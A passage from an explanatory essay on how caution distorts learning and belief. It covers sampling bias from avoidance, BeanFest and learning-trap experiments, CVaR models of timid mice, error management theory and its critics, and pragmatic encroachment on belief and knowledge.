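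Nie and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to have been lucky. In any one trial, the apparent winner's average is probably too high, but the winner varies from trial to trial, and each treatment's average is too low over many trials.

The theorem also applies to people who look for danger. An inspector who keeps testing whichever type of part has failed most often meets the same two conditions, with failures in place of successes, so the average failure rates she records will be too low. Testing dangerous options more heavily therefore tends to make them look better than they are, while avoiding them tends to make them look worse.

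Nie and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations with up to 40 samples. One takes two samples each time, using one to decide what to sample next and the other only to estimate the average. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate, and the expected squared error was 1% to 35% larger than with no correction. Another divides each result by the probability of choosing that option, much as in importance sampling. This also removes the bias, but it made the squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large, and it can't work for an option the sampling method had no chance of choosing.

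Their own correction models how the method made each choice. It removed at least 82% of the bias and always reduced the squared error, by up to 60%. However, researchers have to know exactly how the method chooses and add some randomness to its choices while collecting the data, so the correction cannot be applied to just any existing log.

### Good beans that nobody eats

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game called BeanFest to test how avoidance affects people's beliefs. Players saw one bean at a time and decided whether to eat it. Good beans added 10 units of energy and bad ones removed 10. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and players learned what a bean did only by eating it. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each, then said which beans were good without further feedback. They correctly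 classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 students, to check whether students had simply paid more attention to losses. Some students also saw what each rejected bean would have done, and they learned about good and bad beans equally well. The gap appeared only among students who got no feedback on the beans they rejected.

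Another experiment varied the stakes. Some students gained 10 points for good beans and lost 2 for bad ones, while others gained 2 and lost 10. Students accepted 73% of beans when the gains were larger and 63% when the losses were larger. The gap in learning was significantly wider when the losses were larger, and the lower acceptance rate largely explained this.

In the last experiment, 75 students read forged notes, supposedly from earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. If the notes wrongly praised these beans, the students tried them and soon discovered the mistake. By the fourth time such a bean appeared, they avoided it as often as students who had received a correct warning. But if the notes wrongly warned against the beans, most students kept avoiding them, and at the end many still thought the beans were bad.

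Missing evidence explains only part of the students' pessimism. Even students who had received full feedback tended to call a new bean bad when it was equally similar to known good and bad ones. A simple neural network playing the same game also learned bad beans better than good ones when it got no feedback on rejected beans. But it did not have this additional bias against new beans, so the students seem to have misread some of the evidence they had.

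### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. They showed that people can fall into one by paying attention to too few features. Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe a version of their task in which people decide whether to open packages. Opening a blue, square package loses a point, opening any other package gains a point, and leaving a package closed scores zero. Packages of the same kind always have the same payoff, so false beliefs about them can't be due to bad luck.

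Suppose someone opens a blue square package, loses a point and decides to avoid everything blue. From then on, she gains a point from every package she opens, so her rule seems perfect. She never discovers that blue round packages are good too. If all four combinations of two colours and two shapes are equally common, she averages 0.5 points per package, counting those she skips, when she could have averaged 0.75.

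Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw only the results of their own choices learned the correct two-feature rule, while most of those who saw every result did. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes they had predicted would help, but people still fell into the trap. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists two successful replications. In one, the difference between the two groups was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original study.

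However, people don't always become too cautious. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert studied choices between options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. If payoffs can change, an old loss is weaker evidence of what an option will pay now, which is a good reason to try it again.

### Conditional value at risk

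A learner can also avoid an option because she judges it mainly by its worst outcomes. One measure of an option that does this is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the average payoff in the worst fraction α of cases. For a payoff G with a continuous distribution, it is

CVaR_α(G) = E[G | G ≤ v_α],

where v_α is the value that G falls below with probability α. If the boundary falls within a single outcome, as it can in the engineer's problem, only part of that outcome's probability counts towards the worst cases. With α at 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected payoff. With α close to zero, only the very worst outcome matters.

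*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) equivalently defines CVaR as the expected payoff under the most pessimistic distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is therefore another way of tilting probabilities, but it limits how much each can rise.

| α | Tilted chance of a crack | CVaR of running on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −20.9 |
| 0.5 | 2% | −41.8 |
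| 0.1 | 10% | −209 |
| 0.05 | 20% | −408 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −2000 |

### Timid mice

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, used CVaR to model how 26 mice explored an unfamiliar object. Another team had placed the object in a familiar arena with no predator. At first every mouse approached cautiously, keeping its nose towards the object and its tail behind. Twelve "brave" mice later approached more confidently, then spent less time at the object after an initial burst of interest. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident, but their interest did not decline. Nine "timid" mice never became confident.

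In the model, each mouse thinks that a predator may notice it, and that the danger grows the longer it stays. Let θ_τ be the chance that a predator notices the mouse at step τ of a visit, having missed it until then. The chance that a predator has noticed it by step τ is

h_τ = h_{τ−1} + (1 − h_{τ−1}) θ_τ.

If θ₂ and θ₃ are both 0.3 and θ₁ is zero, the chance of detection during a three-step visit is 0.51. Many safe two-step visits can bring the mouse's estimate of θ₂ close to zero. But if it never stays for a third step, its estimate of θ₃ remains at 0.3, which may be enough to stop it from ever staying that long.

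Shen and Dayan's timid mice also start with strong expectations of danger, which change only slightly after ten safe visits. Curiosity draws them to the object, but it runs down during visits and recovers only slowly in the nest. It runs out before they have learned that the object is safe, so they visit less often and learn even more slowly. None of them has had a bad experience with the object, so a pessimistic starting belief can have the same effect as a bad first result.

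The model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, because every safe visit lowers their estimate of the danger. This might take a very long time, and the experiment was too short to test the prediction.

### Pessimism or aversion to risk

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or was more averse to risk, because a more pessimistic prior with less risk aversion fitted the data as well as a milder prior with more risk aversion. Varying only the priors, with no risk aversion, explained all the behaviour equally well, but varying only risk aversion did not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mice had different expectations, but weak evidence that they were averse to risk.

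The same problem arises with engineers. One engineer knows that only 1% of noises come from cracks, but she uses CVaR with α at 0.05 and so values running on at −408. A second engineer maximises expected payoff and thinks that 20% of noises come from cracks and the rest from worn parts. She gives running on the same value, so the two will make the same choice whatever stopping costs.

A bet that pays out if a shaft is cracked would distinguish the pessimist from the risk-averse engineer. Suppose each can pay 100 units for a ticket that returns 600 if somebody else's machine, which is making the same noise, has a cracked shaft. The pessimist expects to gain 20 units and buys the ticket. The risk-averse engineer judges the bet by its worst 5% of cases and refuses, because she loses 100 units in all of them.

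The two would also respond differently to more evidence. If both see an accurate log of thousands of noises, the pessimist will lower her estimate to about 1% and become less cautious. The risk-averse engineer already accepts the 1% figure, so she will stay as cautious as before. Shen and Dayan make a similar point about their model. In it, a pessimistic prior affects only the mouse's uncertainty about whether a predator will notice it, while risk aversion also gives extra weight to the chance of dying once a predator has noticed it, even if the mouse knows that chance exactly.

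Researchers could also observe the same animal in several settings, since expectations of danger may be specific to one place while risk aversion may be a more general trait. In a related experiment, nine mice encountered a *familiar* object in a new setting. The model's estimates of expected danger and risk aversion were both lower for these mice than for the brave mice that encountered an unfamiliar object. But familiarity should mainly change what a mouse expects, so some of the estimated risk aversion may have been expectation of danger.

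### Worry and avoidance

Over a series of decisions, the effect of CVaR depends on how often the learner applies it. Suppose a disaster happens only if two things go wrong in succession, each with a 10% chance, so the disaster has a 1% chance. If she applies CVaR once to the whole sequence, with α at 0.1, she treats the disaster as 10% likely. If she applies it separately at each step, with the same α, she treats each misfortune as certain, and therefore the disaster too.

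Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, distinguish three ways of extending CVaR to sequences and suggest that the differences matter for understanding anxiety disorders, though they acknowledge that existing experiments do not separate the three well. According to Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Gagne and Dayan have also combined CVaR with prioritised replay to model worry. In this model, an anxious person keeps mentally rehearsing unlikely disasters in search of a way to prevent them. If she decides to avoid the situation, she will get no evidence that the danger was small.

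People without anxiety disorders can also be risk-averse, and their risk aversion can be hard to recognise. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) reanalysed data from healthy volunteers on a two-stage choice task and found that a large minority were quite strongly risk-averse. In other models, their behaviour had looked like slow learning and a habit of repeating earlier choices.

Mahajan and Seymour also describe a different model of anxiety, by Zorowitz and colleagues, in which the person is pessimistic about her own future choices. She values each situation at

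(1 − β) × (value of her best action) + β × (value of her worst action).

Suppose she has three chances to turn back before reaching a danger with a value of −100, and turning back has a value of 0. With β at 0, she values the start of the path at 0, because she trusts herself to turn back. With β at 0.5, she values the last chance to turn back at −50, the one before at −25 and the start at −12.5. She may avoid the whole path, and so never learn that she would have turned back in time.

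### Ways to keep learning

One remedy is to add a bonus to an option's estimated value that shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the agents choosing between the +3 or −1 option and the safe payoff add 3/√n to their average payoff after n tries, an agent who loses every time quits only after her tenth loss. Only about one agent in a thousand ever abandons the option, compared with 544 without the bonus. But if the option always paid −1, each agent would lose 10 units before giving up, instead of one.

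Another remedy is to choose at random some of the time. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, doing this 10% of the time eventually removed almost all of the bias. For the engineer, running a noisy machine one time in ten would wreck a shaft about once in every thousand noises. She would lose an average of 1.6 extra units per noise, and after a thousand noises would probably still have seen too few wrecked shafts to estimate the crack rate accurately. She would do much better to stop every noisy machine and open it up to see what was wrong. She would then have the same advantage as the BeanFest players who learned about the beans they rejected.

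Children seem to explore more without being told to. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies of a task with a learning trap. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned more about how the task worked. But exploring in tasks like this can mean accepting more losses.

These remedies assume that the learner survives its mistakes. A mouse that faces a 1% chance of death on each visit has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred visits. Mahajan and Seymour describe safer ways to begin, such as inborn fear of new things, demonstrations by a teacher, and watching what happens to others. Engineers can also steer a robot towards places where it can predict the results of its actions, although its experience will then come mostly from those places. Inherited caution is useful early on, but it may persist after the danger has gone.

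Learning from others can also spread the hot stove effect. The false warning in BeanFest persisted because the students who believed it did not test it. If the engineer tells her colleagues only that a kind of machine is dangerous, they may avoid it for years because of one bad afternoon. If she also tells them how many times she ran it and what happened each time, they can combine her results with their own and judge how much evidence supports the warning.

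## Unequal costs of error and the threshold for acting

A colleague who tells the engineer to shut down every noisy machine may be giving good advice, even though the shaft is nearly always sound. Missing a cracked shaft is so much worse than stopping a sound machine that she should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Some psychologists think evolution dealt with problems like this by making people overestimate certain dangers. But people with accurate credences will be just as cautious if they act on a small enough chance of danger, so caution alone doesn't show that someone's beliefs are biased.

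### The threshold

Let p be the engineer's credence in some danger. If the danger is real and she takes no precaution, she loses M units more than if she had taken it. That is the cost of a miss. If there is no danger and she takes the precaution anyway, she loses F units more than she had to, which is the cost of a false alarm. The precaution is better on average when

pM > (1 − p)F.

Writing z for M/F, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, this becomes

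p > 1/(1 + z).

If the two errors are equally bad, z is 1 and she should act only when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should act when the probability of danger is above 20%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, when the probability is above about 1%.

In the machine example, a miss costs 1995 units. If the shaft is sound, stopping loses 5 units, while running on loses about 0.91 on average because a part may still be worn. A false alarm therefore costs the difference, about 4.09 units. That makes z about 488 and the threshold about 0.2%. The engineer's credence of 1% is about five times what she needs to justify stopping.

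McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that the threshold falls fastest when the costs are nearly equal. Raising z from 1 to 4 lowers it by 30 percentage points, while raising z from 4 to any larger number lowers it by less than 20. They also allow for people who don't always pick the better action. In their model, the chance of taking the precaution is

1 / (1 + exp{k[(1 − p) − pz]}),

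where k measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. With k at 3, a person needs a credence of about 87% to take the precaution nine times out of ten if the errors are equally costly. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, 29% is enough, and at twenty times as much, 8%. A modest difference in costs can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

### The smoke detector principle

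Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, named the best-known application of this reasoning after the smoke detector, which goes off when someone burns the toast. If an undetected fire is a thousand times as bad as a needless alarm, the detector should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above about 0.1%. When the evidence only just reaches that level, about 999 in 1000 alarms will be false even though the detector is set correctly.

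Nesse argued that natural selection has set many of the body's defences in the same way. As Haselton and Nettle recount in *The Paranoid Optimist*, coughs, allergic reactions and anxiety often occur when there is no real threat, and suppressing them with drugs usually does patients little harm. The principle concerns when the body responds and doesn't require it to overestimate the danger. McKay and Efferson see no need to suppose that coughing involves such an overestimate.

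### Error management theory

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss extended this idea to judgements about other people in their error management theory. They proposed that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because, over evolutionary history, missing a chance to reproduce was worse for a man than being rejected. They also proposed that women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit, because being deserted with a child was worse for a woman than waiting for another partner.

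Haselton and Nettle apply the theory much more widely. People hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. One bout of sickness can make an animal avoid a food for a very long time, but vampire bats, whose only food is always fresh, don't develop this aversion. New business students are more likely than second-years to take an unreturned phone call as a personal slight, perhaps because newcomers have more to lose from missing signs of hostility. The theory also predicts optimism where a failed attempt does little harm, which is why their title describes people as both paranoid and optimistic.

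They derive their predictions from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals among noise. In the notation used above, a person should respond to evidence e as a sign of danger when

P(e | danger) / P(e | no danger) > (1 − p)/(pz),

where p is her credence before she saw the evidence. Haselton and Nettle imagine a walker who sees a long thin object in a place where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If missing a snake costs 50 times as much as fleeing from a stick, the right side is 9/50, or 0.18. The walker should jump back even when what she sees is more than five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake.

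A walker with accurate credences would jump back while thinking there was only about a 2% chance of a snake, which makes a stick about 50 times as likely. Haselton and Nettle describe a stick as over five times more likely at this point, but their figure leaves out how common sticks are.

They call a rule unbiased if it accepts whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more likely. McKay and Efferson object that this works only when the hypotheses were equally likely to begin with. The tremor the engineer felt was ten times as likely with a cracked shaft as with a sound one, so by this rule she would conclude that the shaft was cracked, when her credence should have been about 9%.

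### Caution without a biased belief

Haselton and Nettle also define "adopting a belief" as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. McKay and Efferson's main objection is that this definition conflates belief with behaviour. A walker who jumps back from a stick behaves as if it were a snake, but she may be nearly certain it isn't.

They distinguish four things that researchers might call a bias. Behavioural bias concerns the errors a person makes, and belief bias concerns her credences. The other two are choosing one action more often than another and thinking one state of the world more probable than another, which are usually unremarkable. For example, almost everyone rightly thinks it unlikely that the world will end in the next five minutes.

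A person's choices, errors and beliefs need not all be biased in the same way. McKay and Efferson imagine a man who approaches half the women he meets in a bar. He favors neither approaching nor holding back, but if he is George Clooney, nearly all his errors may be missed opportunities. In a second example, Clooney is willing to approach a woman if there is a 1% chance that she is interested, and he knows that exactly 2% of women are. He approaches everyone and gets slapped 98% of the time. An observer might think him overconfident, even though his beliefs are accurate.

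Accurate beliefs are compatible with this behaviour and usually improve it. A man who thought every woman wanted him would miss no opportunities, but he would waste effort that he could have used elsewhere. Similarly, it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late, but it is better still to estimate its arrival time correctly and get ready with some time to spare.

McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory adds little to ordinary expected utility theory if it means only that people should avoid the error with worse consequences. Its new claim is that natural selection favoured distorted beliefs because of the behaviour they produce. That claim holds only if something prevented selection from producing Bayesian beliefs, an assumption Haselton and Nettle did not state. For example, if estimates of arrival times are going to be wrong anyway, selection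 should favour estimates that are too early over those that are too late.

### Different beliefs, same behaviour

Even someone who knows exactly how often a person takes a precaution can't work out what she believes. McKay and Efferson show this with a second model, in which a person is unsure whether the two errors have different costs at all. Let q be her credence that they do, and z the cost ratio she would then expect. The precaution is better on average if

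p[2 + q(z − 1)] > 1.

When q is 1, this is the threshold derived above. When q is 0, she needs a credence above 50%. Raising p, q or z makes her more cautious, so a change in any of them could explain the same increase in caution. With k at 3, the four people below all take the precaution about 95% of the time.

| Credence in the danger | Credence that the costs differ | Cost ratio if they do |
|---|---|---|
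| 10% | 100% | 19 |
| 20% | 100% | 9 |
| 20% | 50% | 17 |
| 40% | 50% | 7 |

If the true chance of danger is 10%, only the first person has an accurate credence, but she behaves the same way as the other three. Selection could even have made people more cautious while lowering their estimates of a danger's probability, if it raised their estimates of the damage enough. Any observer who tries to separate probabilities from payoffs using choices alone faces a version of this problem.

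### What could rule out accurate beliefs

A biased belief can be useful when a reasoner can't change her rule for acting. Suppose the engineer stops only when she thinks a crack is more likely than not, and she can't change this rule. With an accurate credence of 1%, she would wrongly keep going. But if a bias multiplied her odds of a crack by 488, the cost ratio, she would make the right choice whatever evidence she saw. In this case, the bias would raise her credence to 83%.

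Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest in *The evolution of error* several reasons why selection might have favoured a biased belief over what they call a cautious-action policy. People often lack good information about probabilities and costs, and combining that information takes effort and can introduce mistakes. A biased belief might have used less energy or allowed a faster response. It might also have been easier to evolve from what the brain already had. Selection also can't reach a better design if every path to it passes through worse ones, so a species may be stuck with a bias even when a cautious policy would serve it better.

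They also point to Johnson and Fowler's 2011 model of overconfidence. In it, individuals who overestimate their strength when competing for a resource can use much less information and still do as well as fully informed ones who make a suitable allowance for risk. This is the most specific of the replies because it identifies something the biased individuals save.

The other constraints are possible, but nobody in this exchange had tested them. Johnson and colleagues argue that people are poor Bayesians, and quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in support. But people can be poor Bayesians in many ways, and the theory requires their errors to lean towards the less harmful side. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, accept that such biases can be optimal, but argue that the existing explanations, including benefits from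 overestimating one's chances in a conflict, lacked crucial elements.

McKay and Efferson consider two constraints. The first is that the mind may use the same machinery for many purposes, so improving its judgement in one area might make it worse in another. They note that this fits badly with evolutionary psychology, whose supporters usually think the mind consists of many specialised parts, which selection could improve separately. The second is that brain circuits for Bayesian inference might use too many resources. This fits better, but someone would still have to show that the circuits for a cautious policy, which may need only a rough estimate and a low threshold, would use more than the circuits for a biased belief.

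### Testing what people believe

A bet with equal stakes on both sides can distinguish belief from caution. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that it is empty. But McKay and Dennett suggest in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that if people had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they might well bet that there wasn't one. Either mistake would kill them, so they would have no reason to choose the less likely answer.

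Even when the stakes are equal, people's choices don't always reveal their beliefs. In a 2009 study, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer, predicting each time whether the next attempt would succeed. They paid the same for every correct prediction. People tended to predict streaks, as though the resources came in clumps, but success was as random as a coin toss. Wilke and Barrett saw this as an adaptation for finding food, which often does come in clumps. McKay and Efferson reply that no strategy does better than any other at predicting coin tosses. Someone who knew the sequence was random could have predicted streaks out of boredom without lowering their expected pay.

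They propose experiments in which a biased belief would lose people money. They could tell participants that a shuffled sequence contains exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two outcomes are successes, the chance of a third is 48/98, so a Bayesian would predict a failure, and anyone who kept predicting streaks would earn less on average. They could also alternate between a coin biased towards heads and one biased towards tails, which would make streaks rarer than usual.

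Ten years later, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr used a laboratory experiment to try to separate the effects of present costs from those of inherited biases. Most of the 670 participants repeatedly guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a probability of one in three, and before guessing, each person saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time. In one version, a correct guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the state. In the other, people won or lost 6 francs if the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time in the first version and 58.8% in the second.

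Accurate beliefs can explain most of this change. A red signal raises the probability of red only to about 43%, so a person with no other information should always guess blue if both errors are equally costly. If missing red is twice as costly, the threshold for guessing red falls to one in three, and she should guess red after every red signal, or about 47% of the time. Her rate of red guesses should therefore rise by 47 percentage points, and the participants' rate rose by 42. The comparison is only rough because some participants could see other people's guesses.

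Efferson and colleagues tested for an inherited bias by changing the wording for some participants. They told these participants "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" if the state was red, instead of saying that their income would rise or fall. They hoped to trigger a supposed tendency to see hidden agents behind events, which may have evolved because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. The wording had no detectable effect. This is not strong evidence against the bias, because the wording may have been too weak to trigger it and the experiment recorded participants' guesses but not their credences.

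Their mathematical model shows where a belief bias is most likely to survive. Suppose there is no danger, and people think their signals are right 90% of the time, but a bias makes them see false signs of danger 20% of the time instead of 10%. If their credence in the danger is above 12.5%, the next signal will still lower it on average. Now suppose they think their signals are right only 60% of the time, and the bias makes them see false signs 60% of the time instead of 40%. Their credence in the danger will rise on average, whatever it was before.

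### Reported beliefs

In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, people saw pictures followed by either an electric shock or nothing. When asked, they overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets. The bias was strongest in people who already feared the animals. This is better evidence for a belief bias than jumping back from a stick, because the participants were reporting what they had seen.

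The evidence on courtship is harder to interpret. In a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman who had just met, and male observers saw more sexual intent in the woman than female observers did. McKay and Efferson say that at least one group would seem to be biased, since both watched the same conversation, unless men and women had different experiences before the study that justified different credences. The comparison also doesn't show which group was wrong.

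In 2015, Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban questioned whether men overestimate women's interest at all, since women may understate it when researchers ask. In 2017, Damian Murray and colleagues, including Haselton, tested the competing predictions in a preregistered study and concluded that men do overestimate women's interest. The theory's most famous case therefore has some support, but that support depends on how researchers establish what women really intend.

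Other studies test for the severity effect, the tendency to judge worse outcomes more likely, by varying how bad an outcome is while keeping its probability the same. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn did this in 2009 with a display that let people see how probable an event was. When someone could do something about the event, people judged it more likely if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were more neutral. Keeping the probability the same avoids a weakness of the survey in which people overestimated murders, where the most extreme events were also among the rarest.

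Harris and colleagues explained the effect by the unequal costs of overestimating and underestimating a danger, an idea Elke Weber set out in 1994. An estimate is a kind of action, and can be cautious in the same way. Suppose the engineer thinks the true rate of cracks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%, and each percentage point of underestimation costs z times as much as each point of overestimation. The best figure to report is the one she thinks has a z/(1 + z) chance of being at least as high as the true rate. If z is 4, she should report 8%, although the average of the possible rates is 5%.

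The severity effect could therefore appear in what people say without any change in what they believe. Researchers could test this by paying people for accuracy and penalising overestimates and underestimates equally. If the effect disappeared, it probably came from cautious reporting. If it remained, a change in belief would be a more likely source, though people might still be reporting cautiously out of habit.

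### When a false belief is useful in itself

McKay and Dennett ask whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs for their own effects. To meet their standard, a false belief must itself be advantageous, not just come from a system that works well overall. A smoke detector that sometimes sounds for toast may be better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are still a nuisance, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. By this standard, most of the errors in error management theory are side effects that selection has tolerated.

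McKay and Dennett also exclude reactions that aren't beliefs. A visitor may tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon without thinking she is about to fall. They exclude delusions too, partly because it is doubtful whether delusions are beliefs and whether they help people survive and reproduce. They then consider the theory that belief in watchful gods evolved to stop people from cheating and getting caught. They find no strong evidence that religious belief explains why people behave better after researchers remind them of God.

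The only candidates left are positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's prospects or one's family. Most people rate themselves, their partners and their children as better than average. Parents who overrate their children may take better care of them, and confidence may lead people to make an effort they would otherwise have thought pointless. Here the belief produces the benefit directly, so a lower threshold for acting would not necessarily have the same effect.

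McKay and Dennett's most striking evidence comes from a study by Geoffrey Reed and colleagues of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s. The men who most realistically accepted that they were going to die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms, time since diagnosis and self-reported health. But the men closest to death may have known it in ways these measures missed, in which case declining health caused the realism. To show that an illusion prolongs life, researchers would have to change people's beliefs and see whether they lived longer.

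These beliefs would be just as useful if they were true. A parent who thinks her child is unusually clever takes the same care of the child whether or not she is right. McKay and Dennett therefore expect evolution to have produced tendencies to form certain beliefs without good evidence, and some of those beliefs will happen to be false. They still think true beliefs are more useful in most circumstances.

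### When the costs change

A bias that suited past conditions can do harm when the costs of error change. Haselton and Nettle note that people learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than guns, cars or electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. Such a bias can make people fear one thing needlessly and another too little. Johnson and colleagues add that such a bias may also operate in situations it did not evolve for, as when loyalties that suited small groups hinder cooperation in large societies.

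A person can adapt to new costs more easily if the old ones shaped her threshold rather than her credences. Suppose a new design limits the damage from a cracked shaft, so that running on with one loses 20 units instead of 2000. The cost ratio drops from 488 to about 3.7, and the threshold rises to about 21%. An engineer with an accurate credence of 1% can compare it with the new threshold and keep the machine running, which now loses 1.1 units on average instead of the 5 she would lose by stopping. An engineer whose credence is stuck at 83% because of the old costs will make the same comparison and stop.

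She could correct her odds by dividing them by 488 if she knew that someone had multiplied them by that number, but evolution leaves no record of such a change. She could also look inside the machines she stops. If she never does, each needless stop will seem to her to have prevented an accident.

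## How stakes bear on what counts as settled belief

When the engineer decides whether to stop the machine, she compares her credence in a crack with a threshold that depends on the losses from error, but she takes it for granted that stopping loses exactly 5 units. She gives some credence to the brake failing or the delay losing her a customer, but leaves both possibilities out of her calculation. Philosophers say that someone has an outright belief in a proposition when she takes it for granted in her reasoning instead of treating it as very probable. Stakes may determine which propositions she can safely take for granted, even if all her credences are accurate.

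### Why a bounded reasoner takes things for granted

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. An express train will get him there for $3. Another train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop near the shop, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. The cheaper train costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. He could also allow for a one-in-10,000 chance that the ticket scanner makes him pay twice. That would double the cases from two to four and change the average costs to $4.5002 for the cheaper train and $3.0003 for the express. With ten doubts of this kind, he would have 2048 cases to consider, and the shop would close before he finished.

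Renzo also can't check first whether each simplification is safe, because that leads to the same regress as deciding what to think about. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have an automatic disposition to treat some uncertain propositions as true, and that people override it when the harm a mistake could cause is salient. On their account, believing something outright consists at least partly in having this disposition.

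Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, defines belief by its effect on preferences instead. Roughly, someone believes p if assuming p would change none of her preferences among the options she is considering. In symbols,

Bel(p) ↔ ∀A ∀B ∀q (A ≥_q B ↔ A ≥_{p∧q} B),

where A ≥_q B means that she thinks A is at least as good as B given q. A and B are options that she could really take and is taking seriously, and q is any proposition that bears on her choice or that she has in mind.

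The engineer is 99% confident that the shaft is sound. By Weatherson's definition, whether she believes it depends on what she is deciding.

| Decision | Average gain, using her 99% credence | Average gain, assuming the shaft is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine instead of stopping it | −15.9 | +4.1 |
| Order a spare shaft for 100 units, worth 600 if there is a crack | −94 | −100 |

Assuming that the shaft is sound doesn't affect her decision about the spare, so she counts as believing it when she makes that decision. She doesn't count as believing it when she decides whether to run the machine, because the assumption would make her run it when she should stop it. By the cost-ratio threshold, she would need a credence of about 99.8% to take it for granted that the shaft is sound when deciding whether to run the machine.

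A simpler theory would set one confidence threshold for every belief, say 95%. Weatherson objects that any such number is arbitrary. A fixed threshold would also let a person believe two things without believing that both are true. If she is 96% confident in each of two unrelated claims, she is only about 92% confident that both are true.

An observer can use Weatherson's definition to identify which simplifications are safe, but the engineer can't use it to save effort, because she would have to do the full calculation before applying it. Ross and Schroeder's disposition saves effort, but it depends on her noticing the danger. If the crack never comes to mind, she will go on treating the shaft as sound.

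Outright beliefs also carry less information than credences. Suppose the engineer decides not to order a spare and tells a colleague that the shaft is sound. If the colleague then runs the machine because she said so, he makes the mistake that her 99% figure would have prevented. Her credence was accurate, but what she told him conveyed only that it was high enough for her own decision.

### From stakes to knowledge

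Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, compare two travellers at a station in Boston. The first is going to Providence on holiday and would mildly prefer an express. A stranger says the ticket office told him that the train stops at Foxboro, and she seems to know that it does. The second traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro. She overhears the same remark about a train that is about to leave, and decides she had better check. Fantl and McGrath think she doesn't know that the train stops there, though she has the same evidence as the first traveller.

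They don't rest their case on these intuitions alone. Their argument, applied to the travellers, goes roughly like this:

1. If someone knows that p, and knows that A is the best thing to do if p is true, then she knows that A is the best thing to do.
2. If she knows that A is the best thing to do, it is rational for her to do A.
3. The second traveller knows that if the train stops at Foxboro, it is best to board without checking. But it is not rational for her to do so.
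4. Therefore she does not know that the train stops at Foxboro.
5. The first traveller does know it, on the same evidence.
6. Therefore what someone knows can depend on what is at stake for her.

This conclusion is known as pragmatic encroachment. It conflicts with evidentialism, the view that two people with the same evidence for a proposition are equally justified in believing it.

Pragmatic encroachment need not involve a belief bias. Weatherson accepts that evidentialism is false, but thinks that evidence alone settles which *credence* is justified. Stakes affect only whether that credence amounts to belief. Both travellers can be justified in being 97% confident that the train stops at Foxboro.

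Weatherson later argued, in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* (2012), that this does not cover every case, because some people who are ignorant or mistaken about the odds of a bet lack knowledge for reasons that his theory of belief can't explain. In *Knowledge* (2024), he adds that people lose knowledge because of long odds, meaning that they risk much more than they could gain, and not because of high stakes as such. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure that a meeting is today. Going on the wrong day would lose one unit, and looking at the calendar would lose a thousandth of a unit. Very little is at stake, but she should look, because skipping the check loses a hundredth of a unit on average, ten times as much as looking.

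### Beliefs that vanish when someone offers a bet

Ross and Schroeder object that Weatherson's kind of theory makes beliefs too unstable. They imagine Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but would not bet her life on it to win a penny. The theory implies that she stops believing steel is stronger when someone offers her that bet, and believes it again when the offer ends, though she has learned nothing about steel.

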